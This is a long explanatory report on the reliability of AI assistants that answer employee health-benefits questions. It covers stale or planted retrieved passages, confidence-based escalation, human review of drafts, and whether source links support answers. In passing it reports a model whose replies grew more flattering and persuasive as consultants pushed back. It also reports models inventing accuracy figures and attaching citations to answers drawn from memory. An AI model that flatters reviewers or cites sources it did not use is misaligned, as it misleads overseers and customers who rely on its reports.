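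The search may also find a passage that is wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) compared this case with one where the search finds no answer. Setiawan asked three small models to answer general-knowledge questions from five retrieved passages, and to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. When none of the passages held the answer, the models answered at most 1 percent of the time. Setiawan then replaced the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one (a different singer's name, for example) and put that passage among four that held no answer. The models then answered 41.6 percent of the questions, and 63 percent of those answers repeated the planted error. Asking the models to reason step by step first reduced the share of questions they answered only to 37.8 percent.

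Setiawan points out that the instruction makes a model check whether the passages are sufficient, but a wrong passage can also be sufficient. Larger models may be better at noticing a passage that contradicts well-known facts. That wouldn't help much with the physiotherapy limit, because last year's summary was accurate when the employer wrote it, and no model learned this employer's new limit in training. A date label might help, and so would giving the model the new document.

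### The model reports low confidence

A firm can have the model attach a confidence figure to each answer and escalate those below a threshold to a person. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026), a paper on sorting IT support requests, cites earlier research showing that models' stated confidence is too high. A firm could easily correct for that alone by raising the threshold, but it matters more whether wrong answers get lower figures than right ones.

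In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They gave 16 AI systems questions about hospital patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The task resembles a hard benefits question because the system has to find the facts in one person's file and apply a written rule to them. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher stated confidence 56 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the system, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The systems got 66 to 76 percent of all cases right. In the half where they were most confident, they got 74.5 to 83.7 percent right, so even the best system was wrong in about one in six of those cases.

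In the same data, escalating the less confident half of the cases would have caught about 70 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's wrong answers but only 56 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Picking cases at random would have caught 50 percent. Gemini's stated confidence took only five different values, which leaves little basis for ranking its answers. If confidence worked as well on the 1,000 benefits questions as it did for Sonnet 5, a firm that had staff answer the less confident half would catch 56 of the 80 wrong answers. The other 24 would be among the 500 AI answers sent out without escalation, a selective error rate of 4.8 percent.

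Models with similar accuracy can differ in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. Assuming that people get 90 percent of cases right, Chatrath and colleagues had to send people 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's cases, but only 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's, for the system and staff together to reach 76 percent accuracy. Confidence thresholds for escalation also tend to look better on the cases used to set them than on new ones. Only 46 percent of thresholds set without a safety margin passed a statistical test on new cases, compared with 95 percent of those set with one.

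Models also differ in how readily they escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict recorded outcomes, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then choose between acting on the prediction and escalating it. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, the models acted as if they were more accurate than they were. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when its predictions were about 53 percent accurate, while GPT-5-nano escalated half the time when its predictions were about 91 percent accurate. A firm that replaces one with the other to save money could change how many questions reach staff, even if it keeps the same escalation rules.

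Training can improve the choice. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to weigh the two costs. It then chose correctly almost every time when they also told it how accurate its prediction was likely to be. When they left that out, the model made up accuracy figures and its score dropped to about 84 percent. An insurer that wanted to copy this would first have to measure its assistant's accuracy on each kind of question.

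More reasoning does not reliably help models abstain. *EARS* (2026) cites AbstentionBench, a 2025 test, as evidence that even strong reasoning models frequently answer when they should abstain. Lei and colleagues found that Qwen 3 models refused 74 percent of plain off-topic questions on average without a reasoning mode and 50 percent with one, though two versions improved with reasoning.

As for the physiotherapy answer, its confidence would probably be high, since the old summary gives the number plainly.

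### A second model objects

A second model can read the question, the passages and the answer, and hold the answer back if it finds a fault. This should catch an invented figure or a dropped condition. It won't catch the "30 visits" error, because the second model reads the same outdated summary and the answer matches it.

Setiawan tried two checks that use information from outside the passages. In the first, the same model answered again from memory, and the system withheld the original answer if it differed from a confident second one. With the planted errors, this cut the share of questions answered from 41.6 to 13.3 percent. With sound passages, the share also fell, from 79 to 33 percent, and the check withheld about half of the correct answers. In the second, a separate model looked for contradictions between the passages and the answer from memory. This check did about as well against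 the planted errors and withheld 31 percent of the correct answers, but it failed when the passage and the answer from memory contained the same error.

The trade-off would probably be worse for benefits, because general knowledge is a poor guide to one employer's plan. Such a check might flag a correct answer based on an unusual rule, such as Tennessee's 60-day window for newborns, and pass a wrong answer that matches the usual rule.

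Second models also struggle with answers that only slightly overstate the source. In Mohammadi's test, this was the most common fault left after the extra sentence had stopped most of the gap-filling. For example, "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". In a benefits plan, "most specialist visits need no referral" might become "you don't need a referral", which is false for some patients. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded its own answers, it found unsupported additions in 2 percent of the parts that the text covered. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found them in 17 percent of the same parts. The two models matched Mohammadi's own labels on only 20 and 22 of 30 parts, and on rereading, Mohammadi thought some of those labels were wrong too. If a firm reports that its second model objects to only 2 percent of answers, that model may be lenient.

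Firms can combine triggers, but the triggers are not independent. If they were, and each of the five caught 30 percent of wrong answers, only 17 percent would get past all of them. But a single outdated document that reads clearly can get a wrong answer past several triggers, because the search finds a source, the model's confidence rises, the answer passes the second model's check, and the customer is reassured.

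### What Avery's 90 percent measures

UnitedHealthcare claims that, 90 percent of the time, members who use Avery "have not required assistance from an advocate". This is a containment rate (the share of conversations that end without a person joining) or close to one, since "of the time" could refer to conversations or to members.

Within about a week, some of the trade press had turned the company's statement into a stronger claim. HIT Consultant (2026) wrote that 90 percent of the time members are "able to resolve their issues" without an advocate. HLTH's *UnitedHealthcare Debuts ‘Avery’ as GenAI Care Companion for 20M+ Members* (2026) reported that "90% of member issues are resolved without escalation to a human representative". But Word & Brown's *UnitedHealth Unveils New Generative AI Companion That Is A Sophisticated Chatbot*, in a newsletter for brokers, kept the company's meaning,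 reporting that many members "have not required additional assistance".

The difference matters because a conversation can end without an advocate whether the member got a right answer, believed a wrong one, gave up, or asked HR instead. Avery also handles ID cards, rewards and appointments, so a member who only wanted a copy of their card counts toward the 90 percent without testing any answer about coverage. A firm can also raise its containment rate by making the button for reaching a person harder to find.

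The containment rate would be 90 percent whether 1 percent or 8 percent of the contained answers were wrong. At Avery's planned size, if each of 20.5 million members asked one question a year and Avery contained 90 percent of the questions, each percentage point of selective error would mean about 184,500 wrong answers a year.

To justify calling conversations "resolved", UnitedHealthcare would have to take a random sample of those that ended without an advocate and have someone check each answer against the plan document and the member's own record for errors and omissions. It would also have to find out whether members got what they came for. MedCity News' *UnitedHealthcare Unveils AI Companion to Improve Navigation* reports that the company tracks accuracy, completeness and how often members get in touch again, but gives no results.

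Repeat contact is a useful measure, but it is slow to reveal errors that nobody suspects. The employee with the bad shoulder has no reason to call until the plan refuses to pay for the twenty-first visit. That could be months later, and staff may well log the call as a question about a claim.

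## Checking a draft before it is sent: how often people catch errors

If the employer's benefits team reviewed every draft, an officer would see "30 physiotherapy visits" before the employee did, without anything having to trigger a review. She would still have to notice that the limit is now 20, with nothing in the draft to alert her. The correction rate is the share of wrong drafts that reviewers fix. The closest evidence on it comes from two related jobs, advising people on food assistance and answering patients' messages.

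### An experiment with 125 caseworkers

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for SNAP, the federal food-assistance programme formerly called food stamps. The caseworkers answer questions such as which income a client has to report, much as an HR officer answers questions about a health plan, but they don't decide who qualifies. They may handle a dozen or more programmes, so it is hard to become expert in any one.

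The researchers based 770 difficult multiple-choice questions on errors commonly found in audits of SNAP cases, and two experts confirmed each answer. Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers answered 45 questions each. Thirty-one worked without help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question.

The chatbot was simulated. The researchers generated suggestions beforehand with two OpenAI models. For each question, they chose the most helpful correct suggestion and, if the models had produced any wrong ones, the most plausible of those. This let them set each caseworker's chatbot to one of ten accuracy levels, from 53 percent (21 wrong suggestions out of 45) to 100 percent.

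| Quality of suggestions | Caseworkers | Suggestions that were right | Caseworkers' answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | n/a | 49% |
| Low | 26 | 53–73% | 57.1% |
| Medium | 17 | 80–93% | 73.2% |
| High | 51 | 96–100% | 76.3% |

Even the poor suggestions helped on average, which is a good reason to give staff such a tool. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* puts the average gain in accuracy at 40 percent. This is presumably a relative figure, because average accuracy with suggestions was 70.4 percent, 21 percentage points higher than in the group without them.

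But caseworkers who saw the best suggestions scored far below the 96 percent or more they would have got by copying them. Caseworkers' accuracy rose with the chatbot's until the chatbot was right about 80 percent of the time, then began to level off. On hard questions, caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions still chose a wrong answer 35 percent of the time. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau", attribute it to a lack of trust, and consider it a much larger problem than people following bad suggestions.

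*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76 percent for physicians with access to a language model and 74 percent for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access.

### When the suggestion was wrong

The researchers had a plausible wrong suggestion for 35 of the questions. Some caseworkers saw these questions with the wrong suggestion, some with a right one and some with none, so the three groups can be compared on the same questions. The researchers rated each question's difficulty by how well caseworkers answered it without help.

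| Questions | Right with no suggestion | Right after a right suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% |
| 4 easy | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| 11 medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| 20 hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |

The wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on the easy questions. At least 45 in every 100 caseworkers would have answered an easy question correctly on their own but got it wrong after reading the suggestion. That number is imprecise because it is based on only four questions, but accuracy on the medium questions also fell by more than half.

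Carelessness doesn't explain why caseworkers missed wrong suggestions. About 37 percent failed a check halfway through the test that they were reading instructions closely, but those who passed got only 23.9 percent of the easy questions right after a wrong suggestion, no better than the whole group. Years of experience also only weakly predicted who did well on the test, although *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, a report for practitioners by the same team (Chen, Esposito and colleagues), says that such tools help newer staff most.

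On four of the questions, the right answer depended on the client's circumstances, such as age or disability. Caseworkers got 33.1 percent of these right without help and 6.9 percent after a wrong suggestion. Random guessing would have gotten 20 to 25 percent right. This is limited evidence, but the answers to many benefits questions depend on circumstances in the same way, including the question about the deadline for the five-week-old baby.

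The caseworkers also could not tell how good their chatbot had been. Afterwards they estimated what share of its suggestions was correct, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.04 with the true share, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They followed poor chatbots about as often as good ones, and how often they had agreed with earlier suggestions was a better guide to whether they would agree with the next. This is a problem for plans like Avante's, in which review ends once the benefits team trusts the drafts, because a team can trust bad drafts just as easily as good ones.

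### What review does to the error rate

The formula given earlier for the residual error rate counted the drafts that reviewers spoil as a share of all drafts. Experiments usually report them as a share of the right drafts, and the formula then becomes

residual error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

where e is still the share of drafts that are wrong and c the correction rate, but s is now the share of right drafts that the reviewer spoils.

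Suppose one draft in ten is wrong and reviewers do as well as the caseworkers did on those 35 questions. Then c, the share of wrong drafts that reviewers fix, is 0.185. The caseworkers still chose a wrong answer 27.1 percent of the time after a right suggestion, so s, the share of right drafts that reviewers spoil, is 0.271. Out of 1,000 drafts, reviewers fix 18 or 19 of the 100 wrong ones and spoil about 244 of the 900 right ones. That leaves about 325 wrong answers, a residual error rate of 32.5 percent.

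Without drafts, caseworkers were wrong on 62 percent of these questions, so the drafts cut their errors by nearly half. But if the firm had sent the drafts unreviewed, only 10 percent of the answers would have been wrong. An employer whose staff now answer from memory would gain a lot by giving them drafts. A vendor could not accurately describe the same staff's review as protection against the assistant's mistakes, because the review tripled the number of wrong answers.

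Review lowers the error rate only if e × c is larger than (1 − e) × s. At the caseworkers' rates, more than 59 percent of the drafts would have to be wrong. On the easy questions alone, the threshold would be 33 percent, and if one draft in ten were wrong, about 20 percent of answers would be wrong after review, compared with 25 percent for staff alone.

More than one draft in ten may be wrong when the questions are hard. The best model on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, which tests how well models help people with SNAP, scored 76.93 percent in October 2026. If 23 percent of drafts were wrong, the same reviewers would leave about 40 percent of answers wrong.

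The calculation assumes that c and s stay the same whatever the share of wrong drafts, which may not hold in an office over several months. But the result does not depend only on the calculation, because caseworkers in the high-quality group got 23.7 percent of their own answers wrong even though at most 4 percent of the suggestions they saw were wrong.

### Reviewers who can open the plan document

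Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers not to use Google, chatbots or other outside tools, and the suggestions carried no citations, so caseworkers could check a suggestion only against their own memory, which was right about half the time. An HR officer can open the plan document. She also deals with a few plans from one employer, while a caseworker has to keep up with many public programmes. If she has this year's document open at the right page, she can check "30 visits" by reading one line.

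The test also required caseworkers to pick one of four or five options every time, even to accept the suggestion. In an HR inbox, the draft goes out unless the officer changes it, so she would probably introduce errors into far fewer than 27 percent of correct drafts, but she could more easily let a wrong one through. The experts had also picked the most plausible wrong suggestions available, while some real errors are easier to spot. For these reasons, 32.5 percent should not be read as a forecast for an insurer or a benefits team.

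Review can work very well when the reviewer has a reliable source to check against. *For the record*, a review of studies on AI-written clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Someone correcting a transcript presumably knows, or can find out, what the speaker said. The article also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to catch, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. An insurance answer has this kind of error if it gives the deadline for enrolling a newborn but leaves out the limit on backdated cover.

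The closest evidence on review before sending is a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area each handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. They could edit each draft before "sending" it. On average they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and at least 13 doctors missed each one. Only one doctor addressed all four, and the other 19 each sent at least one faulty reply, as Medical Economics also reported. Yet 90 percent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75 percent that they were safe to use.

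The doctors corrected the faulty drafts about one third of the time. If one draft in ten were wrong and the doctors added no errors to the correct ones, review at this rate would reduce the share of wrong replies from 10 percent to 6.7 percent. The exercise was a simulation with 20 doctors and four faulty drafts, so the true correction rate could be much higher or lower.

Doctors are selective about using AI answers at work. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, covered 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In three trials in live record systems, staff at first used between 12 and 20 percent of the drafts, and in one, they sent only 2.6 percent with little or no editing. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a real-world trial that found no signs of doctors adopting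 a model's assessments in their own notes.

So the laboratory studies may overstate how readily professionals approve drafts. But staff can reject a draft because its tone is wrong or it misses the point, and that is little evidence that they would notice a wrong number in a draft they like. Drafts also save little time if staff rarely use them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that staff at a New York health system used 19.4 percent of the drafts, and that the unused ones added to the work of review. A benefits firm that expects to save thousands of hours needs its staff to accept most drafts.

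Access to the document helps only if reviewers use it. Deloitte describes a pilot for an insurance client in which drafts came with references to the relevant documents, and customer service staff would "quickly cross-check" them. As an invented example, assume that one draft in ten is wrong, and that reviewers who open the document correct 90 percent of wrong drafts and introduce errors into 1 percent of right ones. After review, 1.9 percent of answers are wrong. If reviewers open the document for only half of the drafts and approve the rest without checking, about 6 percent are wrong.

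### Why a competent reviewer misses an error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when one's own judgement or other evidence would contradict it. The clearest estimate comes from a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 images alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On images with a wrong suggestion, correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. Expertise helped these readers considerably, more than it seems to have helped the caseworkers, but even the very experienced readers rated more than half of those images incorrectly.

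Those suggestions were only categories, whereas language models write fluent explanations, which make advice seem more credible, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluency worsens automation bias, but the studies it covered did not test this. People also defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes, so an officer is likely to lean on the draft most when the answer lies in an exception on page 84.

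#### Rare errors

Errors were common in the experiments. Four of the 18 drafts (22 percent) that Biro's doctors saw were faulty. If an assistant is wrong only 2 percent of the time and an officer reviews ten drafts a day, she sees an average of one wrong draft in a five-day week. The other 49 are sound, so she may reasonably start to skim. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* makes this point about AI in general, that people might stop checking facts once it is accurate often enough.

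The caseworkers did not show this pattern. Fifteen of them saw 45 suggestions of which only one, the 43rd or 44th, was wrong. Across the experiment, agreement did not differ significantly between the start and the end or between good and bad chatbots. But the test typically took only about half an hour, whereas an officer's habits form over weeks.

If reviewers do trust an assistant more as its errors become rarer, improving the assistant reduces final errors by less than it reduces draft errors. For example, if 10 percent of drafts are wrong and reviewers correct half of those without introducing errors into the rest, 5 percent are still wrong after review. If a new model halves the draft errors but reviewers check less carefully and correct only a fifth of them, 4 percent are still wrong.

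#### Time pressure

People skip independent checks most when they have a lot else to attend to, according to a 2010 review of automation in aviation, medicine and the military that *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* summarises. If each person spent half an hour a day checking messages, they would have 8.4 minutes per message based on the Allstate figures that Kell reported, or nearly 14 based on the larger headcount in InvestmentNews.

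The 8.4 minutes is calculated from an assumed half hour, not measured from what Allstate's staff do. It is far more than the 37 seconds that the caseworkers typically took per question. But if a hailstorm sent half of a day's messages to a tenth of the 14,000 claims staff, each of those 1,400 people would have about 18 messages, and the same half hour would allow 1.7 minutes for each. In one simulation covered by *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note, although a clinical note is probably longer than a claims email.

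A small benefits team can be worse off. If two officers share 200 drafts a day during open enrolment and each has two hours for the inbox, they have 72 seconds per draft. They can read every draft in that time, but they probably can't look up every answer.

Drafts don't reliably save time either. Caseworkers were about as quick without suggestions as with them. In one live trial that Hu and colleagues reviewed, doctors with AI drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reported a Dartmouth analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, which found that drafts could add editing work. If a manager has cut the team's hours because they expected drafts to save time, the checks are the easiest thing to drop.

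Someone also has to care whether the checks happen. A March 2026 paper cited by Axios found that service workers neglect to validate AI-generated content mainly because nobody is paying attention to the errors. For example, an officer who misses the physiotherapy limit may never hear about the mistake.

### What might make review work better

#### Warnings and confidence scores

A banner saying "AI can make mistakes" is easy to add, but Gosciak and colleagues note that earlier work found limited evidence that warnings help, and that warnings can also reduce trust in accurate suggestions. If one draft in ten is wrong, 1,000 drafts include 100 wrong ones and 900 right ones. A warning that raised the correction rate by 10 percentage points would fix 10 more wrong drafts. If it also led reviewers to spoil another 2 percent of the right drafts, it would add 18 wrong answers.

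*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that the stated origin of a text significantly affected how many edits experts made to it. More edits do not necessarily mean more errors caught, so a firm that measures its reviewers by the number of changes they make would not learn how many errors they catch.

A confidence score beside each draft could help reviewers focus on the doubtful ones, but the models that Chatrath and colleagues tested separated right answers from wrong ones only somewhat better than chance. Even a well-calibrated score may not improve accuracy if people and models make the same mistakes, as Gosciak and colleagues point out. For example, if a plan no longer covers 30 visits, an officer who remembers last year's coverage and an assistant that reads last year's summary will confidently agree on the wrong number.

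Explanations are no more dependable. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, showing the reasons for an AI's output does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. Arguing with the assistant may be worse. Axios describes a Harvard study in which consultants tried to expose mistakes in a model's output, and the more they pushed back, the more flattery and other persuasion its replies contained. An officer who doubts an answer should check it against the plan document before asking the assistant whether it is sure.

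#### Making the reviewer look first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. In a benefits inbox, the software could show the officer only the employee's question, prompt her to find the physiotherapy limit in the current plan document and type it in, and then show the draft. If she types 20 and the draft has 30, the conflict is hard to miss.

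The evidence on cognitive forcing functions is mixed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which tests them in AI-assisted writing, cites earlier work whose title includes the claim that they "can reduce overreliance". *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that their effects may depend on the context and that some studies found they made automation bias worse. It also mentions alert fatigue among physicians. If a firm requires a lookup for every draft, an officer with 72 seconds will learn to type whatever gets her past the screen, so the firm would do better to require lookups only for deadlines, limits and exclusions.

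Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot for the most consequential questions, and should properly cite or vet what they tell clients. Vetting matters more than avoiding the chatbot, because caseworkers in their study who had no suggestions and looked nothing up were wrong on a quarter of even the easy questions in the comparison.

Making the check quicker may achieve more than making it compulsory. Gosciak and colleagues think verbatim policy citations could help, because a motivated caseworker can follow them to the right answer. Their follow-up work is exploring whether citations improve accuracy. Citations might also reduce underreliance. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a study of chatbots that analyse data, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate when they came with citations. This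 effect would lower s, but it would improve c only if citations also made wrong claims look less credible.

Software can do some of the checking before the officer starts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) tested an automatic error checker on drafted replies to patients. The checker agreed with doctors' judgements much more often when it could also retrieve relevant local material. For a benefits team, the useful local material would come from outside the assistant's own document store. For instance, the system that pays claims must already have the new limit of 20 visits to refuse a claim for the twenty-first.

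#### Planted errors

A firm can also measure the correction rate directly by putting drafts it knows are wrong into the review queue, blocking them from going out, and counting how many the reviewers fix. If reviewers fix 20 out of 60 planted errors, the rate is 33 percent, give or take about 12 points. Reviewers can catch far fewer than that. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had put in a paper.

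Biro's faulty drafts and the caseworkers' wrong suggestions were used to measure how well reviewers catch errors. Planting errors might also help reviewers catch more of them, because errors would be less rare and someone would be checking whether reviewers catch them. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, such as last year's limit or a missing exception, because a reviewer who catches absurd mistakes may still approve plausible ones. The firm should also include some correct drafts that look odd, such as one giving a 60-day window for newborns in a plan that has one, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by flagging every draft.

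## Links to plan documents: what a source link shows

An officer with 72 seconds per draft could look up the physiotherapy limit much faster if the draft linked to the right page of the plan document. Firms also show such links to customers, who may take them as proof that the answer is right. How much a source link proves depends on which page it opens and whether anyone reads that page.

Suppose the employer in the newborn example gave parents 60 days to enrol a baby last year, then cut this to 30 days on 1 January. Thirty-five days after the birth, a parent asks how long they have. The assistant replies that they have 60 days and links to page 41 of last year's summary plan description. The page is real and does give 60 days. The parent might infer any of six things from that link.

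| What a reader may assume | A newborn answer where this fails | Last year's page 41 |
|---|---|---|
| The page exists | The address leads nowhere | Holds |
| It is on the topic | It opens the section on dental care | Holds |
| It supports the sentence | It gives 30 days, but the answer gives 60 | Holds |
| It is from the right plan and year | It describes Marketplace plans | Fails: wrong year |
| No other passage overrides it | Another section stops backdated cover after day 30 | Fails: a notice cut the window to 30 days |
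| The reader has checked it | The parent never opens it | Fails unless the parent opens it, and opening it would confirm the 60 days |

A careful parent who follows this link ends up more certain of a wrong answer. Software can easily check whether a page exists, but it is less reliable at judging whether the page supports a sentence. It can check the plan year only if the documents are dated correctly. Someone has to know the rest of the plan to rule out another passage that overrides the cited one.

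### Links that open and pages that support the answer

AI systems that search the open web still invent some web addresses. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links that ten models and research agents gave in answers to research questions. Their software tried to open each address and searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, for any that failed. If the archive had no copy, they counted the address as invented. Depending on the model, 5 to 18 percent of addresses did not open, and 3 to 13 percent counted as invented. The archive doesn't hold every page, so the second range is approximate.

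Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool that tests links and let them correct their own answers. The share of confirmed dead links fell from 16 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, and to below 1 percent for the other two. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the same tool but kept proposing flagged links, and 7.5 percent of its final links were still bad.

Many links that work do not support the answer. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models research 130 questions on the web and write answers with links. Another model then compared each sentence with the page it cited. These are the results for four of them:

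| Model | Links that open | Pages on the topic | Pages that support the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The marking was strict. A sentence failed if the page contradicted it, did not mention it or left the judge unsure, and a link at the end of a passage was treated as the source for all the unlinked sentences before it. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, were more lenient and accepted a statement if any of the cited evidence supported it. They questioned four chat assistants on 100 claims about subjects prone to misinformation, such as health and climate change. Even with the more lenient marking, the cited sources did not support 26 percent of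 Qwen Chat's factual statements and 14 percent of Perplexity's, with GPT-4o and GPT-5 in between. Both studies used a model as the judge, so some of the verdicts are probably wrong.

The amount of searching also matters. When Onweller and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 to two searches or other tool calls, the pages supported 79 percent of its sentences, compared with 17 percent at 150 calls. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80 to 58 percent. A question about one employer's plan should need very little searching, so the figures near 80 percent are probably the better comparison.

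A source link can lead to an official page that does not support the sentence citing it. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, found that readers could not verify 10 to 20 percent of claims from their citations. One report said the UK's competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the official government page it cited gives the date as 3 November. An assistant could get an enrolment deadline wrong in the same way, and readers would be less likely to suspect the mistake because the link goes to an official page.

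Chatbots have made similar mistakes with insurance contracts. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) tested whether they could tell which life insurance contracts covered various scenarios. One scenario applied only to joint survivorship policies, and only one contract was of that type. ChatGPT marked nearly all the contracts as covering it. Gemini marked most as denying it, and often cited descriptions such as "term life insurance", which identify the product but do not justify the verdict.

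### A correct citation that the model did not use

A page can support an answer that the model did not get from it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped cause the statement. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany may produce that answer from memory and then attach a document that agrees. That citation is correct but unfaithful, and it looks the same to the reader as a faithful one.

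Wallat and colleagues looked for this by pasting short phrases from the cited answers of one model, Command R+, into other documents, without supporting context. When the model made the same statement again, it cited the altered document 12 percent of the time if the document was random, and 57 percent if it was relevant to the question but previously uncited. So the model seems to choose some citations by matching words. The 57 percent applies only to these altered documents, so it is not the share of the model's ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

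Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested this more directly in *Cited but Unused* by replacing a fact in the retrieved passages, such as a date, with a false one and asking the question again. A model that still gave the original fact must have taken it from memory. Six small open models did this for 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the claims that the researchers could classify. The rate also depended on how far the false date was from the original. For one model, it was 4.6 percent at two to five years and 16.3 percent at more than a century.

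The four larger models attached citations to 89 to 100 percent of these answers from memory, about as often as to answers from the passages. None of the citations on answers from memory could support the answer, because the researchers had removed the original date from every passage. A standard automatic check of whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of answer apart. A firm that uses such software to approve its links should test it on links it knows to be wrong.

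An unfaithful link does the customer no immediate harm if the answer is right, but it may hide the fact that the answer will not change when the plan does. Suppose an assistant answers "30 days" because it learned the federal minimum in training, and links to a plan page that also gives 30. If the employer extends the window to 60 days and loads the new page, the assistant may keep answering 30 while linking to a page that gives 60.

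A firm can test for this before release by changing the deadline to 45 days in a test copy of the plan and checking whether the answer changes to match. In about a quarter of the cases that Abbas and colleagues recorded for their largest model, the output gave the planted value but also included an objection that the source looked wrong. In a draft for a benefits team, an objection like that would show the officer what to look up.

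### When the assistant may use only approved documents

Onweller and colleagues tested only web search, so their percentages don't apply directly to an assistant that answers from an employer's approved documents, as Flimp's does. Such an assistant's software can take each link from a list of stored files, so the model never has to write an address. This largely eliminates invented addresses and links to unreliable websites.

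The model can also quote from such a set very accurately. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a developer's account of its healthcare phone agents, reports 99.4 percent accuracy in quoting plan policies, based on internal tests. But the parent on day 35 also needs the assistant to pick the rule that applies, work out whether day 35 is too late, and mention the Marketplace if it is.

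A closed set can still contain old documents. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses almost the same example as the newborn question, a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions match the question about equally well, so a search cannot identify the current one without information about dates. The paper cites VersionRAG, a system that tracks document versions and answered 90 percent of questions about them correctly, compared with 58 percent for ordinary retrieval. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, reports that ordinary retrieval gave an outdated fact 15 to 40 percent of the time when it had to answer. His evidence is weaker because he sells a product that addresses the problem and his examples come from software.

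An old document can make an answer worse than no document would. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) studies cases where outdated text overturns an answer that the model gets right without retrieval. Date labels reduced the problem when they were reliable, but the paper warns against simply preferring newer documents. This matters in benefits because an employer may load next year's plan in October for open enrolment, while a baby born that month comes under this year's plan. Each document therefore needs the dates it applies to, as well as the date it was written.

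A source link also needs to name the plan. Gartner acknowledged that his tag for authoritative documents is ambiguous, because a contract binds only its parties. A vendor that serves 200 employers could have 200 authoritative answers to the newborn question.

### Exceptions and cross-references

Even when the store holds only the current plan, the passage that best matches a question may not be the one that decides the answer. *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal, 2026) gives an example from a real plan. The plan's diabetes section lists insulin pumps as a benefit, subject to all the conditions in the section on durable medical equipment. For glucose meters, it refers to a separate document on prescription drugs. A search for "insulin pump" will readily find the diabetes section, and a link to it would look convincing,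 but the conditions are in the equipment section.

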